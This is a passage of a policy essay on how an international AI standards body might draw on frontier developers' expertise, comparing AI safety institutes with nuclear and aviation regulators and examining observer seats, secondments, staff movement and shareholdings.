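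The extra British money comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which mentions developing technical standards as one of its purposes. The American figure is a ceiling, since Congress provided "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ. Press comparisons of the two institutes differ because of the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves it out and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer includes it and gives the UK institute almost six times as much. (CAISI has since been through a change of name, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

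A much stronger CAISI would cost little by the standards of government spending. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, to do everything the administration has asked of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to put CAISI's role into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million.

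IFP's estimate may be too low. It puts computing costs at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $6 million a year. OpenAI will spend that much on computing power roughly every hour in 2026. IFP also assumes that most tests can run for many years before they need major changes, which seems optimistic when models improve this quickly. The UK institute's warning about cheap tests suggests that running them properly will also cost more than IFP estimates.

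Public bodies find it hard to hire AI experts because companies can pay them far more. IFP's model budgets for a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, though IFP accepts that senior researchers would need more. Epoch AI recounts that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was offering top researchers enormous pay packages and recruiting some of them personally. Some people take public jobs anyway. Davies, for example, chose the UK institute over a technology job in San Francisco. A group of rich countries could easily afford a team of 200 experts even if each cost $1 million a year. The total would be $200 million, or 0.4% of what OpenAI is spending on computing power.

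Political interference is harder to fix with money, because a government can employ capable experts and still decide without them. In April, according to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI appears to have tested Mythos days before the Commerce Department's export controls took the model offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision.

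Most countries have far less capacity than Britain or the United States. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical safety, evaluation and verification.

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) considered which groups of countries should write AI standards together. A small group of like-minded countries scored high on expertise and low on legitimacy, while a globally inclusive group scored low on expertise and high on legitimacy. Many delegates to a body as broad as ICAO would therefore have no national experts to consult and would have to rely on the developers or on a few better-equipped governments, some of which did not sign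 the September call.

### How nuclear and aviation regulators keep up

Nuclear regulators have long overseen companies that know their own plants better than anyone else. Many regulators use a technical support organisation, a separate body of experts that analyses safety for them. GRS does this work in Germany. In France, a public institute with about 1,700 staff did it until it merged with the regulator in 2025. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own analysts and also pays national laboratories for research.

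Suppose a reactor vendor calculates that after a large pipe breaks, the metal tubes around the fuel would reach 1,000°C, below the American limit of about 1,200°C. The regulator's experts can build their own model of the plant and simulate the same accident, using software that public laboratories developed. If they get 1,150°C, the vendor has to explain the difference. The experts already understand reactor physics, though they still need the vendor's drawings and pump data.

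This works partly because governments built the first reactors, so they had the knowledge from the start. The physics also never changes, so software from decades ago can still be useful, but an AI support organisation would have to keep rebuilding its tests. The UK institute is the closest thing to one so far, although it does not support a regulator with the power to approve or ban a model.

In aviation, NASA and its counterparts in Germany and France study icing, noise and metal fatigue independently of the manufacturers. Regulators do research too. In 1984 NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) crashed an old Boeing airliner in the California desert by remote control to test whether a fuel additive would prevent a fireball. The additive failed, and the FAA dropped the idea of requiring it. The two agencies owned the aircraft and so could test it however they wanted, but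 an AI institute has that freedom only with an open-weight model.

Manufacturers still know the details of their own aircraft best, and this has had fatal consequences. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave an automatic system much more power to push the nose down than it had first described to the FAA. Key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change until after the first of two crashes.

Aircraft manufacturing is also more concentrated than AI. Airbus and Boeing take nearly all orders for large jets. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made more notable AI models than any other companies in 2025, but together they made fewer than half of the total. So the small number of frontier developers can't explain why they would have more influence than aircraft manufacturers.

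General technical knowledge is more widely held in aviation than in AI. Boeing knows things about the 737 that nobody else does, but any good engineering school teaches aerodynamics and metal fatigue. Frontier AI developers know their own models best, and they also hold much of the newest knowledge about how large models behave in general, because few others can afford the experiments. Still, universities publish a great deal of AI research and can experiment on open-weight models, and independent testers such as the non-profit METR add to what is publicly known.

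Given the UK institute's findings, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in arguing that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. But the institute works on unreleased models only because the companies let it.

### Borrowing the developers' own tools

Public bodies have begun to use developers' models for their own technical work. Britain is spending £100 million of public money on an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The face value of the credits could therefore be twice the government's contribution, though providing them probably costs the companies less than that value.

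The lab won't regulate AI developers, so this is not in itself a conflict of interest. A standards body would be in a more awkward position if it accepted a similar offer and used a developer's model to write tests or check calculations. The developer could see some of the body's work, unless the contract prevented this, and could threaten to end the arrangement. The FAA, by contrast, can check Boeing's figures without borrowing Boeing's aircraft. An AI body could instead run open-weight models on its own computers, but its tools would then be several months behind those of the companies it was checking.

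Buying help from another company doesn't always avoid the problem. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale doesn't train frontier models, but Meta took a 49% stake in it in 2025.

### What money could buy and what would need a law

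Governments could close much of the gap in computing power and testing skill with money. There is some support for this in the difference between the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, which has a smaller budget. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. But budget may not be the whole reason, because the UK institute also has better political backing, and the US administration's ban on publishing might explain CAISI's absence from the documents.

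Skill in training models would be much more expensive to acquire. A public laboratory could learn a good deal by training medium-sized models, as the Allen Institute has done. But no standards body could match the frontier, because that would mean competing with OpenAI's $50 billion. It would probably have to settle for experts who understand training well enough to question what developers tell it.

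Money alone can't secure access to unreleased models or to developers' plans. A company may open a model to public testers because they find faults for free, but it can withdraw access when the results become inconvenient. A legal duty would be more reliable. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. It also allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Transformer reports that a draft US bill, which its sponsors have not introduced, would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's advice.

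An AI body modelled on ICAO or the IAEA would have to leave such duties to states, mainly the United States and China. Those states would then have to agree to share what they learned, but they would have commercial and military reasons to withhold much of it. A well-funded body with excellent testers might therefore be able to check almost anything a developer said about a model already on sale, but have to rely on the developer's own account of its next model.

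## Observer seats

An observer seat is the most open way for a company to tell a standards body what it knows. The holder has the right to attend a committee's meetings, speak and submit papers, but not to vote. At ICAO and the IAEA, the holder is usually a trade association, which can send employees of its member companies.

States nominate committee members, who, unlike observers, take part in decisions. A company employee can attend as an observer or as part of a national delegation, where they speak for a government. The same Boeing engineer could attend in either role, so a list of names doesn't always show whom each person represents.

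### Industry observers at the IAEA

Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, governments nominate the members of each committee. Members are supposed to consult people in their own countries and then present a national view. They also decide whether a proposal or draft can go forward. The agency may invite international organisations and non-governmental bodies to observe, permanently or for a particular meeting. It considers invitations case by case, and observers normally pay their own costs. The terms list no right for observers beyond attending.

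There are also few observers. In *End of Term Report*, Gandhi (2024) counted 57 member states and eight international organisations on the nuclear safety committee between 2021 and 2023.

In practice, though, observers take an active part in meetings. In June 2026 the World Nuclear Association (2026), the industry's main trade body, sent three people to the transport committee, one each from the association, the French nuclear fuel company Orano and ALARA Logistics. They told the committee about differences between countries' transport rules and about carriers and ports that refuse radioactive cargo. They also proposed a new project on the outlook for nuclear transport. Only members can approve work on a new standard, but an observer can evidently raise a subject with them.

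A more specialised trade body, the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), has been an observer at the IAEA for over 20 years. According to WNTI's *About the IAEA*, it takes part in the transport committee and in all of the technical expert groups that study particular issues for the committee. The expert groups may matter more than the committee seat, because a text is easier to change while specialists are still working out the details. An organisation that has attended for two decades also probably remembers why a paragraph is worded as it is, even if the officials who agreed to it have moved to other jobs.

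Observers can also keep their members informed. In March 2025, WNTI's *IAEA Safety Standards* (2025) alerted members to a new draft of the transport regulations, with a table showing what had happened to earlier comments. The IAEA had put the table and a clean copy of the draft on its web page, but a small shipping company could rely on WNTI to notice them.

The World Nuclear Association also has a working group on reactor designs called CORDEL, short for Cooperation in Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing. Reactor vendors would like to sell the same design in many countries without changing it for each regulator. The association's *Nuclear Deployment & Value Chain Working Groups* describes CORDEL as the "voice of industry" on standardising designs and streamlining regulation. An IAEA (2025) list of participants in a forum for regulators of small modular reactors names twelve member countries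 and three observers: the European Commission's research centre, the OECD's nuclear agency and CORDEL.

Regulators use this forum, which doesn't write safety standards, to discuss reactors that most of them have never overseen. Gandhi's report recommended that the nuclear safety committee prepare to revise its standards for such designs because states lack experience of operating them. CORDEL can therefore speak to regulators while they are still forming their views on a subject where vendors know more than usual. It is probably the IAEA observer whose position is most like a frontier developer's.

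### Fourteen to one at ICAO

ICAO's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP) recommends standards for aircraft noise and emissions. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) found from attendance lists that industry supplied about 31% of delegates at the four full meetings since the Paris climate agreement. At the latest meeting, in February 2025, industry delegates outnumbered those from environmental groups 14 to 1.

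A Guardian report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Industry has executed a ‘corporate capture’ of UN aviation body*, gives the numbers behind that ratio. Trade associations sent 72 people and environmental groups sent five. The aircraft manufacturers' association alone had 41 delegates, more than any country. Another eight people worked for aviation or fossil fuel companies but sat in national delegations.

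The ratio had been seven to one in 2019 and ten to one in 2022, according to InfluenceMap's *Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude* (2025). It rose again by 2025, even though industry sent fewer people than in 2022. An earlier Guardian article, republished as e-mc2.gr's *Revealed*, counted 125 industry delegates in 2022, at least 16 of them in national delegations, and 11 environmental delegates. Excluding those 16 leaves 109 from trade associations. By 2025 that number had fallen by about a third, to 72, while the number from environmental groups had fallen by more than half.

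Observers have no votes, but a team of 41 can be in many places at once. CAEP has 11 working groups, which do the research behind its proposals. Five environmentalists could not cover them all, even if every group admitted them. ICAO doesn't publish the groups' membership, but InfluenceMap searched LinkedIn and found industry staff in several of them, including three people from the oil company Saudi Aramco in the fuels group.

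The committee also works in secret. Journalists can't attend, and delegates must sign non-disclosure agreements, which carry "unlimited financial liability" for observers, according to the Guardian. ICAO published the report of the February 2025 meeting seven months later. The report listed the attendees but not the companies they worked for or who had said what. By contrast, IAEA files such as the *DS539 MS Comments Comment Resolution Table* (2025) name the country and organisation behind each proposed change.

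InfluenceMap concludes that industry has captured ICAO's climate policy. It cites the weakening of CORSIA, ICAO's offsetting scheme, and ICAO's efforts to get states to oppose environmental taxes on flying, which the airlines' association IATA also opposes. The tax evidence is suggestive at best, because governments with large airlines have their own reasons to dislike such taxes, and ICAO might have taken the same position even if no airline had been present.

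InfluenceMap isn't neutral about the outcome either. The think tank says it takes no position on government policy, but it assesses policies against climate benchmarks, and its transport manager, Lucca Ewbank, said ICAO needs "a hard course correction". Its verdict of capture depends partly on this view, unlike its count of delegates.

An ICAO spokesperson replied that the organisation was committed to more transparency, and that anyone can watch the Council and Assembly make the final decisions. Technical standards, the spokesperson added, need detailed input from industry experts, which may include commercially sensitive information. That justifies keeping an engine maker's test data confidential, but not hiding which company argued for a weaker limit. One CAEP delegate told the Guardian much the same, and the United States asked for greater openness in 2022. The IMO, the UN's shipping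 agency, lets authors publish their submissions to its environment committee.

Climate rules are probably not typical of ICAO's work, since airlines gain more from fewer crashes than from lower emissions. Industry observers on a safety panel may also sit beside pilots and air traffic controllers, whose own associations send experts. Observers on safety panels are therefore probably less one-sided than those on CAEP, ICAO's environmental committee.

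CAEP may still be the better guide to AI, because misuse of a model, like aircraft emissions, mostly harms people other than the company and its customers.

### Company staff inside an AI standards committee

Europe already has a committee that writes AI standards, JTC 21, and company staff hold a stronger position on it than observers do. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in 2021. Its technical standards support the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in workplaces, schools and courts. Once the European Commission has approved one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

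CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members. For *Bias baked in*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people involved in the committee. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Academics and think tank staff made up 16% and civil society 9%. The American companies it found on the committee included Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so this is evidence about the technology industry in general more than about frontier developers.

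The European Commission has given two different answers on who makes up the majority in JTC 21. While Corporate Europe Observatory was preparing its report, the Commission acknowledged that most participants came from industry. In a later reply to the EU's ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

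Neither count covers a verified list of the committee's more than 200 experts. The two may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted its 24 consultants as independent, the corporate share would have dropped from a majority to 38%. Consultants don't have to reveal their clients, so outsiders can't tell which way of counting is fairer.

Companies enter JTC 21 through national standards bodies, usually by paying a membership fee. A multinational can join in every country where it has a branch, which lets it place staff in several national delegations. One anonymous expert described seven people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, expressing very similar opinions, which the expert had at first taken for consensus.

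The national delegations vote on the drafts, but the groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment do not. EU law guarantees these groups a place, and the Commission gives them about €4.2 million a year in total for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. They still have some influence. The small-business group, for example, runs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.

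The observers at JTC 21 are public officials. Seven Commission staff attend without a vote and explain the law to the experts, but they don't take part in drafting. The Commission can still refuse to approve a finished standard. It declined to apply its usual conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, arguing that they would exclude AI providers and their expertise.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025 that the process was neither transparent nor balanced. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

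The committee's attempt to work faster may be a more useful warning for an international body. The standards were late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed them up. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that small groups of already active experts would finish the drafts, and that a standard could skip its final formal vote if the vote after public consultation was positive. This is a sensible way to save time, but it favours people who were already involved. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. An AI standards body that tried to work much faster than ICAO would face the same problem.

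### Private workshops and shared signatures

During the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, model providers, including frontier developers, had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs without other stakeholders present. The Code is a voluntary guide to how these companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part.

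The advantage of private workshops over a committee is that a developer might tell a chair about a weakness in its next model that it would never mention in front of its competitors. However, nobody else is there to question its claims, whereas in an open committee the next speaker could correct an observer who exaggerates. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, later concluded that big technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early in the process. These advantages did not give every company what it wanted, since Meta refused to sign the finished Code.

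Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that industry's involvement in standard-setting, together with the discretion the AI Act leaves to providers, could weaken the limits on AI agents. This is a prediction, and there is still little evidence on whether private access changed the wording of the Code.

In November 2026 company heads moved further from the role of observer. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine heads of state and government as signatories, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, alongside the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. (This appears to be the text that the press called Macron's Paris Call.) Policymakers, researchers and developers committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards.

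A committee can adopt a text over an observer's objections, but signatories can refuse to sign, so drafters have to use wording that the companies will accept. The developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The Finnish call in September, which no companies signed, included a request for mandatory testing.

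Companies may not be responsible for the softer wording, though. Britain, France and Japan, which signed the Paris text but not the Finnish one, might have insisted on the qualifications. By signing, the companies also publicly promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, a promise observers don't make. The declaration isn't a treaty and sets no standards. But if an AI standards body grew out of agreements like this one, developers might expect to keep the position they had at the start, and they would see a seat without a vote as a demotion.

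### If developers lost their seats

An AI standards body could refuse to admit developers as observers, but most of their views would probably still reach it. Governments could include those views in their own comments on a draft. IAEA committee members may bring experts to meetings, and some industry employees already attend ICAO meetings in national delegations.

The World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests, and its conferences do not admit tobacco companies as observers. Reuters reported in 2017 that Philip Morris International had lobbied national delegations anyway, and had tried to get more officials from outside health ministries onto those delegations.

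Removing observer seats could therefore make influence harder to see. When WNTI speaks in the transport committee, everyone knows it represents the companies that ship nuclear material. If those companies persuaded four governments to make the same point, the point would look like the independent opinion of four regulators. JTC 21 already has this problem with the seven colleagues from seven countries.

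Without observer seats for developers, the body would also lose a chance to correct errors early. A developer's engineer who noticed a faulty test during drafting could point it out at once from an observer seat. Otherwise, the correction might have to wait until governments commented on the draft, and the body might have shortened that stage to save time.

An observer seat adds fairly little to what a well-connected company can already do, and the developers' near-monopoly on expertise only partly changes this. If a developer's observer told a committee that two-hour hacking tests give results too erratic to use in a standard, the British delegate could ask the UK AI Security Institute whether this was true, but a delegate from a country with no such institute might have to take the developer's word for it. Regulators in the IAEA's transport committee are less likely to depend on industry's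 word, because many of them have overseen radioactive shipments for decades.

One knowledgeable opponent in the room may be enough to reduce this advantage, so the body could do it at little cost. It could give seats to national AI institutes, universities and independent testers such as METR, and pay their travel costs, which the IAEA normally leaves observers to cover themselves. It could also limit the size of delegations, so that no association could bring 41 people to face five. These measures would not help with claims about an unreleased model that no outsider had tested. On such claims, a developer's observer would have an authority that aircraft makers rarely have.

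An observer seat would be most useful to a developer whose home government stayed outside the body. If neither the United States nor China joined, OpenAI and Alibaba would have no home delegation to represent them. They could approach other governments through their offices abroad, as multinationals do in JTC 21, but Germany or Kenya might see little reason to argue an American company's case. The body would also need these developers to attend its meetings, because it would be writing standards for their models without their governments' help.

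Because the body would grant the seats, it could require observers to publish every paper they submit, name the employer of everyone they send and let the minutes record what they say. ICAO's environment committee has done almost the opposite, and an organisation founded in 1944 is slow to change its habits. A new body could set these requirements before admitting any developers.

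## Seconded experts and former company staff

A seconded expert works temporarily for an international body while another organisation pays their salary, and may help write drafts that observers can only comment on. ICAO's *Secondment Opportunities* describes the organisations that lend experts as "governments and other official bodies", which seems to exclude companies, but in practice company staff can join international bodies in several ways.

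Suppose a reactor vendor employs an engineer who knows a new type of fuel. She could be seconded to the IAEA's secretariat for a year or more, or she could keep her job and attend a few drafting meetings as a consultant. She could also advise her country's delegation, helping her government argue its case, or leave the vendor and join the agency's permanent staff. According to an IAEA (2015) recruitment brochure, staff owe allegiance solely to the agency, whereas experts nominated by their countries come in for particular tasks, such as preparing standards.

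### Cost-free experts at the IAEA

The IAEA calls its secondees cost-free experts. They are free only to the agency, as Brookhaven National Laboratory points out in its description of the American programme that supplies them for nuclear safeguards. *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), an IAEA leaflet for governments, sets out the procedure. When the agency needs a skill that its staff lack or its budget cannot cover, it writes to states that might pay for an expert. A state can also offer one first, but the agency checks that it needs the post before sending a formal request.

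The IAEA has three types of post for seconded experts. For type A, the state proposes at least three candidates, and the agency interviews those who meet its requirements and chooses one. The state pledges to cover the full cost, and the agency makes the job offer only once it has the money. The expert becomes an IAEA employee on a UN grade, for one or two years at first and seven at most. Type A experts must not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority. They also may not manage staff, represent the agency, formulate policy or make decisions.

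The donor state pays a type B expert's salary directly rather than through the IAEA. The expert's duties depend on a separate contract, and the leaflet does not repeat the ban on outside instructions for type B. Type C, for experts from developing countries whose currencies are hard to exchange, is similar except that the agency shares the cost. Anyone who needs confidential safeguards information must be type A, evidently because the agency wants the most control over the people who see its most sensitive material.

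The vendor's engineer could arrive by either of the first two routes. Her government might ask the vendor for names, and the vendor might give her two years' leave and promise to keep her job open. If she were a type A expert, the IAEA would pay her salary with her government's money. The leaflet does not say whether the vendor may reimburse the government. If she were a type B expert, she might stay on the vendor's payroll, since Brookhaven says that an "organization within a Member State" can pay such experts directly. However, Brookhaven is describing safeguards posts, and companies might not be allowed to pay experts who work on safety standards.

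The engineer would make no decisions, but she might draft a paragraph, and a committee with hundreds of paragraphs to review will leave most of them unchanged. The ban on outside instructions would do little to prevent bias, because an engineer who has spent ten years with a vendor already knows what it wants. If she also expects to return, she has a reason to care what her old managers think of the text.

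### Secondees and advisers at ICAO

ICAO's rules are more open to sponsors other than governments. The secondment policy that its Council approved in May 2022 allows sponsorship by a government, an international organisation outside the UN system, or an "educational, scientific, research or other" institution (ICAO, 2022). ICAO's *Administrative Instructions on Secondment* (2014) include non-governmental organisations among the bodies that have offered support. Neither document lists companies, but a trade association could plausibly qualify.

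ICAO normally announces each secondment to all member states and on its public website, and the Secretary General makes the final choice. The sponsor either deposits the salary with ICAO or keeps paying the expert directly. Secondees do not represent their sponsor. They must sign a declaration about conflicts of interest, including conflicts involving the sponsor, and should not be responsible for policy or money. Even so, some work in offices involved in setting standards. ICAO's *Technical Support Expert, Airworthiness* advertises a two-year post in the bureau that gives technical guidance to the Air Navigation Commission, which reviews every draft annex.

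Secondees also keep strong ties to the organisation that sent them. In ICAO's model agreement, the expert remains an employee of the sponsoring government, and either side can end the arrangement with 60 days' notice. Secondees must wait six months before taking a paid job at ICAO itself, but this cooling-off period doesn't stop an engineer from returning to an aircraft maker immediately.

Advisers have even looser obligations to ICAO. ICAO lets each state bring a delegate, an alternate and advisers to its large air navigation meetings, and members of its expert panels can bring advisers too. An adviser from Boeing would still work for Boeing and owe no loyalty to ICAO. ICAO can turn down a secondee, but it has much less say over which advisers a government brings.

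### Moves between developers and national AI institutes

No AI standards body exists yet to take seconded staff, but people already move between developers and the national AI institutes. A job advert from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, left DeepMind in December 2023 to join AISI as a research director, started work in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist.

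Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that within days of his joining, AISI asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments so that the technical details were right. He had recently worked for DeepMind, whose parent company, Google, was one of the 16 AI companies that made these voluntary safety promises in May 2024. There is no sign that Irving favoured Google, and a text with technical mistakes would have helped nobody. But former company staff could influence a standards body in the same way, because the person best able to correct a text has often just left a company that it covers.

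The American institute has also hired from developers. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. In April 2026, the government removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that Burns was still going through onboarding, whereas ABC News reported that he had been hired and then fired. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, so having worked for a developer can also count against a candidate.

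Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run a science office at the Department of Energy. Fall resigned after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. Since then, the head of the parent institute has also served as acting director. Adam Beaumont, a recent head of the British institute, also came from elsewhere in government. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

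People move in the other direction too. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. In Britain, DSIT, the department that AISI belongs to, publishes the conditions it sets for senior officials who leave:

| Official and former role | New job | Gap between jobs | Limits on lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy | Anthropic, external affairs | 18 days (March 2025) | No contact with government for three months, and no lobbying to benefit Anthropic in particular for a year |
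| James Lowe, head of AI engineering | Anthropic, technical staff | None (December 2025) | None listed |
| Liam Wilkinson, head of AI incubation | Tony Blair Institute, engineer | 13 days (April 2026) | No lobbying for the institute for a year |

The last row comes from DSIT (2026). None of the three jobs is at AISI, so the table is only a guide to how the department treats people with similar knowledge. McGregor's conditions were also fairly permissive, because they allowed work on all aspects of an agreement between Anthropic and the British government.

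The department's rules mostly cover lobbying, but a standards body would face a greater risk from technical staff who leave. For example, a tester who has seen the secret questions in a biology test might join a developer the next day. All three officials had to promise not to use privileged information, but nobody outside the company could easily tell whether they had kept such a promise. A body would do better to replace the questions whenever someone who knew them left.

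More senior figures have made similar moves. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) gave official advice on the appointment. Matt Clifford, who helped build the taskforce that became AISI, joined Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funder, and later gave up the chair. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI* calls such moves an "insidious corruption of public life", but The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* points out that nobody has accused Clifford of anything improper. These moves show that developers can hire people who know how the British government makes decisions, but not that any official did a future employer a favour.

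Outside organisations also second staff into government. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026) reports that two outside institutes placed senior staff in DSIT, and that Faculty, a British AI company, placed one person there. The Tony Blair Institute also hired a senior civil servant who was leading the government's AI programme and seconded that person straight back, so the official kept the same job but now had an outside employer.

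American law is stricter about who can lend staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and non-profits but not from commercial companies. Technology investors can still fund those universities and non-profits. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser hired under this law, responded to criticism of such funding by saying that he had obeyed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

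### A drafter with shares in Anthropic

A former employee may have no contact with a developer and still own part of it. This became a more practical problem on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The company had raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.

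Suppose a researcher left Anthropic in the summer with 20,000 shares and now drafts security rules for an AI standards body. At the stockbroker Needham's target price of $150, her shares are worth $3 million. If she could sell only 10% at first, she would still have $2.7 million in Anthropic. She is choosing between two versions of a rule, and she thinks the stricter one would cut Anthropic's share price by 2%, which would cost her $54,000.

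Few technical standards would move the price of such a large company by 2%. But the effect she expects could influence her even if she is wrong about it, and she might not notice. Her interest could also make her too strict if a rule would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

Officials often recuse themselves from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. This works for awarding a contract, but a safety standard for frontier models affects every frontier developer. An official who came from Anthropic would have almost nothing to do if she recused herself from every decision that affected the company.

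Selling the shares is a better answer, and AISI has done something similar. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce that preceded AISI in June 2023, he owned stakes in several AI companies. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his holdings in Anthropic and two other companies within the taskforce's scope at a price calculated as of the date he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise in their value. He arranged to receive no personal profit from his stake in a fourth company, Stability AI.

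Hogarth needed special terms partly because private companies' shares have no market price. A drafter who holds shares in a listed company can sell them once any restrictions end. But listing makes a standards body's inside information more valuable, because anyone who knows a strict draft is coming could trade the shares before the draft is published.

The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* reports that Anthropic considered making every employee sell shares on a schedule fixed in advance. Such a plan would stop our drafter from timing her sales around a draft, but she would still gain from a higher share price until she had sold her last share.

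### Whether former staff keep their employers' outlook

The argument that this channel would be stronger in AI has three premises: a standards body needs people with current frontier skills, only developers train such people, and those people keep their old employer's outlook or interests.

The first two steps apply mainly to standards about training AI models, because the body would find few experts on training who had not worked at the developers. The IAEA can recruit from regulators and public laboratories that have trained reactor specialists for decades. An AI body that took an expert on secondment from a government institute such as AISI might still get someone who had learned the work at DeepMind.

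The third step is the weakest, because some former staff become their old employers' harshest critics. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left after four months, before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Some critics still work for the companies, and International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October have publicly disputed its stated reasons.

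These cases show that some former staff don't stay loyal, but they are weak evidence about the typical former employee. The news covers public resignations and misses people who leave quietly and still agree with their old employer. Axios also notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had stayed for years, presumably until their shares vested. They could therefore still own shares in a company whose policy they oppose.

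A critic can also share a developer's assumptions. Coxon and the executives he left may disagree about whether to build superhuman AI, but they all think it could come soon. A committee of such people might write strict rules about models escaping human control and pay too little attention to other problems, such as errors in medical advice. The rules might not serve any company's interests, but they would still reflect the worldview of a small professional group.

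Irving's case suggests that a former employee's outlook can last for a while and then change. On leaving DeepMind, Irving believed that most of the safety research worth doing fitted better inside a developer. After two years at AISI, Irving called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on "AI lab blinders". Irving had already advised on the Seoul Commitments before this change of view. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it suggests that a standards body should worry most about new arrivals, who also have the most current skills.

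### Cooling-off periods, divestment and pay

If recruits had to wait out a two-year cooling-off period between leaving a developer and joining the body, their loyalties might fade, but so would their knowledge of how the latest models work. The body could instead hire them at once but, for the first year, keep them away from tests of their old employer's models and have someone from a different background review their drafts.

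A waiting period after staff leave hurts the body less than one before they join, since it has already benefited from their work. But few researchers will accept a post that stops them from working in their own field for a year afterwards. The body could pay them during that year. At $200,000 each, ten leavers a year would cost $2 million, which is small compared with the cost of running good tests.

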